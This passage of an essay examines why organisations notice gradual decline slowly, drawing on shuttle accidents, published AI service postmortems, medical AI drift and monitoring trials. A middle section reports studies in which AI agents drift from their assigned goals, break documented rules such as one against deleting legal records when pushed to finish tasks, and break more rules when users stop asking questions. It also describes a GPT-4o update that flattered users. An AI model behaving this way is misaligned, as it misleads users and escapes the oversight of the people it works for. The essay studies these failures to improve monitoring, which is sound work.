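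The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 looks like a repeat of an earlier failure. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return. NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. NASA flew the next mission without fixing the problem, and the mission after that was Columbia's last.

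The Columbia accident board compared the loss of Columbia to the loss of Challenger. The comparison is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she worked with the board and helped write that part of its report. Even so, the records of foam loss existed before anyone applied her theory to them.

### Practice that moves away from its rules

Vaughan explains how people come to accept a particular warning sign. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained more generally why organisations lose their safety margins. He pictured daily work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the workload becomes intolerable if it crosses the second, and an accident can happen if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers push it away from the second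 by saving effort. Both pressures move work towards the third boundary, where an accident becomes possible.

People feel cost and effort every day, but often cannot see where the safety boundary is. Extra safeguards can make the boundary harder to see, because when one fails, another usually prevents any visible harm. Eventually an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour is enough to cause an accident. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save money and effort, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while they were kept up.

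Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described a related process in his book on the 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Under the written rules, no aircraft was supposed to enter the area before fighters had checked it. But helicopter crews had long been entering before the fighters, and units had adapted other procedures to suit their own work. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". This drift caused little trouble while the units worked apart, but when they suddenly had to rely on one another, each assumed the others were still following the original rules.

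In Snook's account, the danger grows without any increase in accidents or errors, because the new habits work well until an unusual situation arises. A chart of outcomes would not reveal this danger, so an overseer would have to measure how far practice had moved from procedure, for instance by watching a random sample of ordinary days.

Both accounts are hard to test because almost any history fits them. Nobody can locate Rasmussen's safety boundary in advance, so if an accident happens, the organisation must have drifted over it, and if none happens, it presumably hasn't reached it yet. Departures from procedure are also common. If nearly every workplace has them, investigators will find them before nearly every accident, whether or not the departures contributed to it.

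A defender can reply that the accounts do make predictions. Safety margins should shrink faster when budgets tighten, and units whose practice has moved further from the rules should later have more accidents. Researchers could test these predictions by auditing many similar units at regular intervals and tracking their budgets and accidents. They cannot test them by studying individual accidents, including the ones that inspired the accounts.

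### What hindsight does to a trend

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people descriptions of historical events. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

The bias affects experts too. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. The colleagues who faulted the treatment of the patient with the blood clot also knew about the heart attack. Cook and Woods cite surveys in which 70 to 82 percent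 of anaesthetic incidents were blamed on people, and argue that such verdicts are social judgments made after the fact rather than scientific findings.

Hindsight also affects which figures look relevant. All four flights launched with joint temperatures below 65 °F had damaged or heated rings in the boosters' main joints, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected ones would be about 1 in 250. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it singles out temperature from everything that varied between flights and uses a cut-off chosen after seeing the data. The focus on temperature is only partly hindsight, though, because Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching below 53 °F the night before Challenger launched with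 a joint at 31 °F.

The same data show the danger of looking only at failures. The Presidential Commission plotted the temperatures for only the flights with ring damage, then for all flights. The first plot has points scattered from 53 to 75 °F with no obvious pattern. The link between cold and damage appears only in the second plot, which includes the many warm flights without damage.

Like the first plot, a collection of accident reports is selective. It leaves out the ships whose officers noticed the error and the organisations that accepted a defect and never suffered for it. Some of these cases appear in the reports by chance. Flight 006's engine had also lost thrust at high altitude on two flights earlier the same week. Both crews descended, restarted it and continued, and without the later accident these incidents would have been recorded only in a logbook. Hot gas also routinely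 reached the seals in ground tests of the Titan rocket, whose joints were the model for the shuttle's, but the Titan programme is not a standard example of the normalization of deviance. An engineer pointed out in 1984 that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure.

Accident reports cannot show how often people miss a slow change. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review that looks for Bainbridge's problems in newer systems, acknowledges that it cannot show how widespread those problems are because it relies on published and reported cases.

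Defenders of case studies reply that a single well-recorded accident can prove that a mechanism exists and show designers what to change, and that case studies aren't meant to estimate a rate. The Royal Majesty accident, for example, is enough to show that an alarm can fail because its reference contains the same error as the data it checks. The flight recorder registered the angle of the control wheel before anyone knew how the flight would end, so hindsight cannot have altered it. Vaughan likewise used documents written before the Challenger accident to reconstruct what engineers believed at the time.

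This defence is strongest for the ship and the aircraft, where engineers can repeat the sequence of events in a test or a simulator. It is weaker for claims about what people had come to see as normal, because even documents from the time need interpreting, and whoever decides which ones matter already knows about the disaster.

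## What happened when deployed AI systems got worse

Companies now publish some accident reports on the AI systems they run. The failures are less dramatic than a ship running aground, and the companies have reasons to judge themselves leniently. But the reports give dates, which show roughly how long a decline lasted before anyone fixed it.

### Claude in August 2025

People use Anthropic's AI model Claude through a chat website, other companies' software and a programming tool called Claude Code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

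On 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to one version of the model, Sonnet 4, began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. New software introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious mistakes in code. The other sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this happened to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

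Users began complaining in early August. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault. It corrected the routing on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

A hypothetical example shows why the problem was hard to notice in the first weeks. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 5 percent of answers, and to 25 percent of those from the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises from 5 to 5.16 percent. About 170,000 ratings would be enough to detect this rise with a d′ of 3, and a service with millions of users may collect that many quickly. But the rate also moves for other reasons, such as a rumour that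 the model has got worse. Those movements can last for days, and collecting more ratings does not remove this autocorrelation. If 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, the rate would be 8.2 percent, a rise much harder to mistake for the effect of a rumour.

Such rumours are common, and the software developer Simon Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded. In the case he was writing about, the complaints were right, because a botched software upgrade had made another version of Claude worse for 56.5 hours that August. An engineer who has seen many false alarms has good reason to demand strong evidence, but will then be slow to accept a complaint that is correct.

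The average rate also didn't show how unevenly the problem affected users. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server, while others noticed nothing, so the reports contradicted one another.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. A temporary fix from December 2024 had hidden the fault in how Claude chose words, much as the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006 hid the effect of the failed engine. The fault appeared when engineers removed the fix, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

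### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, a similar Anthropic report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasoned by default, because long reasoning made the program appear to freeze. On 26 March, it tried to reduce computing costs by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later step, so the model repeatedly lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse.

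Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and again found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had also passed several human and automated code reviews. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

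Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had by then cancelled their subscriptions, and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said the company's earlier responses had made them feel "gaslit".

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on live systems. The 2026 faults did not affect the basic service that other companies' software connects to, so they do not show that Anthropic broke this promise, only that checks on one part of a system don't cover the others.

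### A sudden change that passed its tests

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind happened much faster. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version. Before its release, the update had done well in standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which tries a new version on a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to the users'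 approval than to the testers' unease.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes combined to cause the problem. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted such ratings, so, like the Royal Majesty's position alarm, it checked something against a standard that shared the same error.

An A/B test also normally compares a new version with the one it would replace, so its baseline moves with each release. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. If the increase in flattery had been spread evenly across them, each test might have found a small change that users liked, and no single weekend would have stood out. A comparison with the version from the previous May would have shown the whole change.

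The table gives the time from the start of each problem to its correction. For GPT-4o, that period ends when OpenAI began restoring the old version.

| What went wrong | Began | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests went to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude produced stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
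| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code lost earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code kept answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The two slowest corrections were for a fault that at first affected under 1 percent of requests and for a change whose downside Anthropic had measured and thought small. This fits the theory, but six cases are too few to prove it. Anthropic also found the last fault quickly partly because it was already investigating, and a broader set of tests revealed the fault through a 3 percent drop in one evaluation. The table also leaves out any faults that nobody found.

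In most of these cases, somebody noticed the problem early. Users noticed Claude's decline within days or weeks, OpenAI's testers noticed something before the release, and Anthropic knew that less reasoning meant slightly weaker answers. The companies responded late because they took the reports for noise in the first case and judged the problem acceptable in the other two.

### Hospitals, where the patients change

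A medical AI system can get worse without anyone altering it, because patients, scanners and doctors' habits change. In spring 2020, COVID-19 disrupted a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 American hospitals and found that daily alerts rose 43 percent, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the program off that April. Staff could hardly miss the extra alerts, but if the same change had made the program send fewer, nothing would have drawn their attention to the fault.

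Whether anyone can see a slower change depends on what they measure. In 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues took models that predict kidney injury and tested them on nine years of later records from American veterans' hospitals. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before but increasingly overstated the risk, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed the problem.

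In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, Ali Kore and colleagues concluded that a model's performance alone is a poor guide to whether the images it receives have changed, for example because of COVID-19. Statistical comparisons of the images can help, but how well they work depends heavily on the number of images and on the patients. A change in the images that doesn't reduce accuracy may be harmless, so an alarm based on images will sometimes be correct but not worth acting on.

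Regulators have begun to ask for monitoring after a product is in use. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance encouraging makers of AI-enabled devices to plan for it, and that September the agency asked for public comment on how to detect and respond to drift. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Neither the draft guidance nor the Act specifies how large a decline the monitoring must be able to detect, or how soon. A hospital could therefore have a monitoring plan that satisfies both and still take a year to notice that an error rate had doubled.

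### What a reviewer can learn from 20 cases a day

How long it takes to notice that a system has got worse depends mostly on how many cases someone checks. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. A reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen cases a day and recognises every error. Overnight, the agent's error rate doubles to 4 percent.

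The reviewer reads 140 cases a week and normally finds 2.8 errors on average. After the error rate doubles, the average is 5.6. She would find six or more errors in about one normal week out of 16, so six errors in a week are no reason for alarm. At the doubled rate, she would find six or more in only about half of the weeks.

After 30 days at the new rate, she expects 24 errors instead of 12. If she decides in advance to raise the alarm at 19 or more, she has about an 87 percent chance of catching the doubling and about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If she wanted a 90 percent chance of catching it, with false alarms as rare as they are with a 3-sigma limit, she would need eight weeks.

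The table shows how many errors she should expect to have found in total if the error rate rises evenly from 2 to 4 percent over 60 days and then stays at 4 percent.

| Days since the change began | No change | Sudden doubling | Gradual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 12 | 24 | 15 |
| 60 | 24 | 48 | 36 |
| 78 | 31 | 62 | 51 |

With the gradual rise, she has found only three extra errors after 30 days. After 60 days she has found 12, as many as after 30 days of the sudden doubling, but the count also varies more by chance over the longer period. It takes until day 78 for the extra errors to stand out from chance as clearly as they did after 30 days of the sudden doubling. She would also have to start counting on the right day and compare the total with the number expected at the old rate of 2 percent.

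By day 78 of the gradual change, the agent has made about 1,900 extra errors, compared with 1,200 in the first 30 days of a sudden doubling. The gradual change does less harm per day at first but more harm in total before the person monitoring the agent detects it.

Reading more cases a day helps less when the rise is gradual. If she read 100 cases a day instead of 20, she could detect the sudden doubling in six days instead of 30, and the gradual one in 44 days instead of 78. Reading five times as many cases cuts the time to detect the gradual doubling by less than half, because much of the evidence appears only after the rate has risen further.

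These figures assume a better reviewer than most. If she recognised only half of the errors, she would need to read about twice as many cases to get the same signal. They also assume that she reads random cases from all of the agent's work, and experiments with agents suggest that some parts of that work are much worse than others.

### Agents that depart from their instructions

An agent's behaviour can change during a single long task, even though the model itself stays the same. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made some of the first measurements of what they call goal drift. They put models in charge of an imaginary investment fund and gave them a goal, such as maximising profit. News articles and emails from people connected with the fund then argued for a different goal, such as lowering the carbon emissions of the companies it owned, without ever ordering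 the change. The researchers measured how much the pressure reduced the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks:

drift score = share in a run without pressure − share in a run with pressure

If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. When the instructions plainly stated profit as the goal, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Instructions to pursue the goal and ignore everything else reduced the drift considerably.

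In another version, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit first and then return to lowering emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on course after 64. Filling the same space with one repeated word caused much less drift, so the length of the record alone was apparently not the cause. Drift increased when the record contained many earlier replies made of random text, which suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern the record contains. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

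The agents' mistakes were more often omissions than wrong actions. They often bought the right new stocks but kept the old ones they should have sold. A reviewer who reads a sample of an agent's trades would miss these mistakes, because a sale that never happened is not in the sample. To catch them, she would have to compare the fund's whole portfolio with its goal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found practically no drift over 30 steps in newer models under the same kind of pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Several continued in the wrong direction or failed to correct it fully, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. An organisation that replaces a drifting model mid-task may therefore think it has solved the problem while the new model continues the drift from the old model's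 record.

Programming agents show the same kind of change within a dozen tasks. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule and placed comments in the code that argued against it. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by not repeating a security check, and the comments argued for more security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the first task and in all ten by the ninth, so a test of only the first task would have found no violations. The two other models almost always kept the rule. However, the comments caused most of the violations in the study, and agents broke rules more readily when a comment appealed to security or privacy, so these figures do not predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

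Two studies found that agents became less likely to follow their instructions even when no one argued against the rules. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an agent that helped people reflect on their lives was told to keep its replies short. It did so in 82 percent of replies early in a session and 62 percent after the fifteenth turn. It was also told to challenge people gently, which it did in 1.2 percent of cases, but that rule is much harder to check by counting. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) estimates that the odds of obeying an instruction fall by about 5.6 percent with each further function, or unit of code, that an agent writes. At that rate, an agent that obeys 90 percent of the time at first would obey about 74 percent of the time after 20 more functions. The actual decline was uneven, and the researchers noticed it only while exploring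 their data, so it needs a proper test.

Most declines of this kind start over with each new session, so a chart of daily averages would stay level. A reviewer who reads mainly the beginnings of sessions would see the agent at its best. But if people gradually give agents longer tasks, more of the work will come from the late parts of sessions, and the average will get worse even though the model has not changed. This may be happening, since *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures in which the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its agents nearly doubled in three months.

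Lee and her co-authors also cite a change in the people overseeing the agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. To test how a user's attention affects agents, Lee's team gave them tasks that were impossible to finish without breaking a documented rule, such as one against deleting records needed for a court case. The team varied whether the instructions pushed the agent to finish and how a simulated user responded. The table shows the results for three freely available models.

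| Pressure to finish | User | Runs in which the agent broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 38.9% |
| Extra | None | 68.8% |
| Extra | Says "I trust you" and tells it to continue | 65.3% |
| Extra | Asks why it took its last step | 41.7% |

The rates are high because every task was impossible within the rules, and scripted replies are a crude imitation of real users. But the comparison between the last two rows is fair, since only the user's replies differed. If users ask fewer questions as they gain confidence in an agent, it may break more rules while the people who could notice are checking less often. A chart of the model's scores on a fixed set of tests would not show this, because the change is in how users oversee the model.

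Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those in these experiments. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best model they tried.

### Harm that builds up across a society

Some researchers argue that the greatest danger from AI could also build up in small steps, without any one system failing in a way that an operator would report. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the argument in six claims:

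1. The economy, culture and governments currently produce more or less what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
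5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one spreads. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the law to become wealthier.
6. If enough of them stop serving people, humanity could permanently lose the ability to influence its own future, or even to meet its basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Kulveit and his co-authors support it with states funded by oil revenue, which rely less on taxpayers and tend to give them less say. The comparison is suggestive, but oil states still need people to run their offices and armies, so they are only a partial test of what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

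*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a path to a visible crisis. In this scenario, different AI systems cause separate harms, such as fraud, surveillance, unemployment and false information. These harms spread between connected parts of society and make one another worse. Each weakens society's ability to recover, until a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, the shock is a cyberattack on power grids on three continents.

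People in that story can see each harm but may miss the total, because separate groups study social, catastrophic and existential risks and nobody adds them up. Suppose five agencies each watch one indicator with an alarm at 3 sigma, the noise in the indicators is independent, and all five are 1.5 sigma above normal. At any one reading, the chance that at least one alarm goes off is only about 29 percent. The sum of the indicators is 7.5 sigma above normal with noise of about 2.2 sigma, so an alarm on the sum, set at three times that noise, would go off 64 percent of the time.

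Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her theory. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. But societies recovered from the pandemic, which supports the objection. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that admitting the complexity makes better monitoring possible, but she lists the early warning signs of a critical threshold as an open question. Like Rasmussen's account of safety margins, her theory is therefore difficult to test, because nobody knows where the boundary is until society has crossed it.

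Both papers can easily be read as predicting that nobody would notice, and Kulveit and his co-authors do give reasons to expect this. Growing wealth could hide a loss of influence, and the harms might be of a kind that people have never had to recognise. They also point out that many social systems have no fixed outside baseline to measure against.

The economy, though, does have such a record. According to the same paper, workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. If that share fell by half a percentage point a year and otherwise varied by about one point from year to year, a statistician could detect the fall in the fifth year, or in about the seventh with an autocorrelation of 0.5. Either would be a hundred years or more before the share reached zero. There is no comparable record of influence over laws or culture. Kulveit and colleagues propose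 several measures, including the share of major business decisions that AI makes and the share of popular content that it produces. These measures would be most useful if recording began before the change had gone far.

However, none of the six claims requires people to be unaware of the process. On whether people would notice and stop it, the paper mostly explains why they could not stop it. A company that refused to replace its staff with AI would lose to one that replaced them, and a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be protected from the market but would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on their taxes.

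Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both scenarios feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, possibly long before AI reaches the abilities they fear. The resulting upheaval could slow or reverse the trend, or cause damage of its own.

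The objection is strong against the claim that a smooth decline is likely, but weaker against the claim that a decline is possible, because opposition can fail and Jedlička uses his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, and they expect governments with AI-run police and armies to be able to predict and prevent protests.

Users who noticed that Claude Code had got worse complained and cancelled their subscriptions, and the company reversed its changes within weeks. They had influence because the company needed their money. The third claim is that people would lose this kind of influence as AI did more of the work. They could then still notice problems as well as they do now, but have less and less effect on them.

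## Trials of displays, alarms and training

Researchers have tested redrawn charts, alarms, feedback, training and automated monitoring as ways to help organisations notice a decline sooner, though mostly with sudden changes. In several trials, people learned that something had changed but did little about it.

### Temperatures or frozen lakes

Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether slow warming seems more serious when a graph shows whether a lake froze each winter than when it shows temperatures. They showed each of 799 Americans one graph of about 80 winters in an invented town known for its ice skating. The graph showed either average winter temperatures or only whether the lake had frozen. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town. A second experiment used records from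 five real lakes, and a third asked people whether they saw a turning point in the data.

| | Temperature graph | Freeze graph |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact rating, invented town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Average impact rating, real lakes | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Saw a turning point | 56% | 73% |
| Saw no turning point | 15% | 7% |

The difference for the invented town was 0.40 standard deviations. People who saw the freeze graph also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The researchers had generated the data with a steady trend, so the turning points people saw were an illusion. People who saw a turning point gave higher impact ratings.

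Liu and her co-authors explain the illusion with a Bayesian model. The model assumes that the data changed once and works out how probable each year is as the date of the change:

P(change after year i) ∝ P(data up to year i, given the old level) × P(data after year i, given the new level)

For temperatures, a level is an average with a fixed amount of scatter around it. The model can treat a few mild winters as scatter, so it spreads its probability for the date of a change over many years. For a freeze record, a level is the chance that the lake freezes, with no separate term for scatter, so many frozen winters followed by mostly ice-free ones point to a particular date. Given too small a value for the temperature scatter, the model began to pick out particular years in the temperature record too.

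The model explains why people who saw freeze graphs agreed more closely on the date. It explains less well why more of them saw a turning point at all, because it assumes there was one. Some of the turning points may also have been partly real. If the chance of freezing fell steadily from 100 percent to zero over the whole period, the record's correlation with time would be about 0.58. The correlations went up to 0.7, so in some graphs the lake probably went from always freezing to never freezing in a shorter time.

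The comparison also slightly favoured the freeze graphs. Liu and colleagues gave the two graphs in each pair the same correlation with time, but reducing temperatures to "froze" or "did not freeze" discards information. If a lake freezes in half of all winters, this lowers the correlation by about a fifth. A freeze record with a correlation of 0.47 therefore implies temperatures with a correlation of about 0.59, a clearer trend than the temperature graphs showed. For the experiment with real lakes, the researchers chose the five with the strongest trends in freezing, not temperature.

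The freeze graph still drew higher ratings when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph. The line made the warming easy to see, so the freeze graph probably changed how much the warming seemed to matter rather than whether people detected it. Every graph had some upward trend, so the experiments can't show how often a freeze graph would make people see a change when the climate was stable.

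An illusion of sudden change may seem a minor problem to someone trying to interest the public in a real trend, but it could cause more trouble for an overseer. If she believes that errors jumped in March, she will look for something that happened in March, even though the system may have been getting worse since the autumn. She would also detect the change later if the insurer recorded only whether each day's count was above 40. The calculation that detected the drift in the earlier example on day 22 would then need until about day 29.

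The fixed threshold is worth copying, because water freezes at the same temperature whatever people have come to expect. The insurer could mark every day with more than 50 errors, which would be about one day in 25 before the drift and nearly one in two once the average reached 50. Showing these marks beside the daily counts would make the decline more striking without hiding that it was gradual. Liu and colleagues recommend such a combination for climate data but did not test it.

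### Trend displays for anaesthetists

Anaesthetists watch several variables at once during an operation, any of which may start to rise or fall. In five simulations, anaesthetists from two hospitals indicated when they first noticed a change. They were faster with a graph of past values than with a numerical display, and slower when there were more variables or when the graph was less tall. The graph had no advantage when the numerical display contained as many past values, so seeing the past values seems to have helped more than the format they were shown in.

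Software can also summarise the history in a single number. One such number, Trigg's tracking variable, uses the same kind of surprise as the delta rule:

tracking variable = smoothed surprise / smoothed size of surprise, ignoring direction

If readings fall above and below expectation equally often, the differences cancel out and the result is near 0. If they all fall on one side, it is near 1 or −1. In a test with simulated blood pressures that moved to a new level, a signal based on this variable identified 94 percent of the changes after an average of 140 seconds, while five anaesthetists identified 85 percent after 162 seconds. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. The signal also had an advantage because it used the settings that had identified the most changes.

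The tracking variable would be much worse at detecting a slow drift. With a weight of 0.2 and a drift of 0.05 sigma per reading, it would settle at about 0.3, but the signal required at least 0.92 four times in a row. The formula takes its expected value from a rolling baseline, so an anaesthetist looking at a chart of the whole operation might notice the drift long before the software did.

### Control charts in hospitals

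Two large randomised trials tested whether control charts, which compare results with the range that ordinary variation would produce, improve care. *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020) studied 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery in 40 French surgical departments. Surgical teams in one group of hospitals received control charts and regular feedback on their patients' outcomes. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, a review that covers this trial, reports that the charts and feedback reduced major adverse events, such as deaths, repeat operations and stays in intensive care, by 0.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or about 9 fewer patients harmed per 1,000.

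The American trial found no such benefit. In *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*, Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021) added control charts to the usual monitoring of infections after 13 kinds of operation at 29 hospitals. Each hospital began using the charts for different groups of operations at randomly assigned times over three years. The charts led to 104 formal investigations, compared with 25 from the usual monitoring. Yet 0.87 percent of operations monitored with the charts led to an infection, compared with 0.79 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

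When staff investigated the increases the charts revealed, they found that 90 percent of the 502 infections they analysed involved at least two departures from ten recommended practices. Without the same figure for uninfected patients, it is unclear whether the departures caused the infections. The larger number of investigations is also ambiguous, because a chart with a looser criterion leads to more of them whether or not it is more sensitive.

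Infections were so rare that even a good chart would have been slow to detect an increase. Each group of operations at a hospital averaged about 47 operations a month and one infection every two and a half months. If a hospital monitored one group alone and that group's infection rate suddenly doubled, the extra infections would take nearly two years to reach a d′ of 3. A chart that raised the alarm much sooner would often give false alarms.

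The French trial is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the surgeons detected declines earlier. They received feedback as well as charts, and regular discussion of results might have improved care even if no chart had shown a change. In both trials, an outside organisation prepared the charts, so a hospital that had to make its own might do less well.

### Arrows and warnings

A dynamic positioning system holds a ship in place by controlling its propellers and thrusters, while an operator watches for faults. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested an aid for these operators on 22 people with no experience of the job. Participants monitored nine numbers, such as wind strength and distance from the intended position. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to detaching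 the ship. In half of the scenarios, they had spent the previous two minutes on an unrelated task.

The aid put an arrow next to any number that changed by more than a set amount within five seconds. The arrow stayed on the screen after the number settled. The table shows the share of correct responses.

| | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Watched throughout | 80% | 70% |
| Interrupted | 58% | 78% |

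The arrows made up for what people had missed during the interruption. They did not help people who had been watching, whose apparent fall from 80 to 70 percent could be chance. After an interruption, people took 24 seconds to choose correctly with arrows and 26 without, still much longer than the 15 seconds people took when they had watched throughout. The arrows showed what had changed, but people still had to work out what it meant.

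An aid of this kind can miss a slow drift because it compares each number with its value a few seconds earlier. The error in the Royal Majesty's assumed position grew by about 1.3 metres every five seconds. If the arrow for position required a change of 2 metres, it would never have appeared in the 33 hours before the ship ran aground. Comparing each number with its value at the start of the watch would have been more useful.

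Even an explicit warning may not lead people to use a backup instrument. In *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2006), 102 students ran a simulated juice factory, where they mixed liquid from two tanks and had to avoid overheating the mixture. They practised with displays that showed hot as red and cold as blue. They then learned that gauges gave the same information and that they should switch if one kind of instrument caused trouble.

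For two of the three groups, the colours began showing hot liquid as cool partway through each round, while the gauges stayed correct. Each time, the program warned one of these two groups by pausing, drawing arrows between the colours and the gauges, and displaying a message about a possible mismatch. The table shows how many students completed each round without overheating the mixture.

| Round | Colours correct | Colours wrong, no warning | Colours wrong, with warning |
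|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 38% | 32% |
| 2 | 100% | 29% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 53% | 32% |

The warnings made no clear difference. In the first round, students took longer to decide after a warning, so they seem to have noticed it. By the third round they no longer slowed down, apparently because they had got used to the warnings. Students in both groups with wrong colours added less liquid at a time instead of switching to the gauges. Youmans and Ohlsson describe this as trying a weaker version of the action that had caused the trouble.

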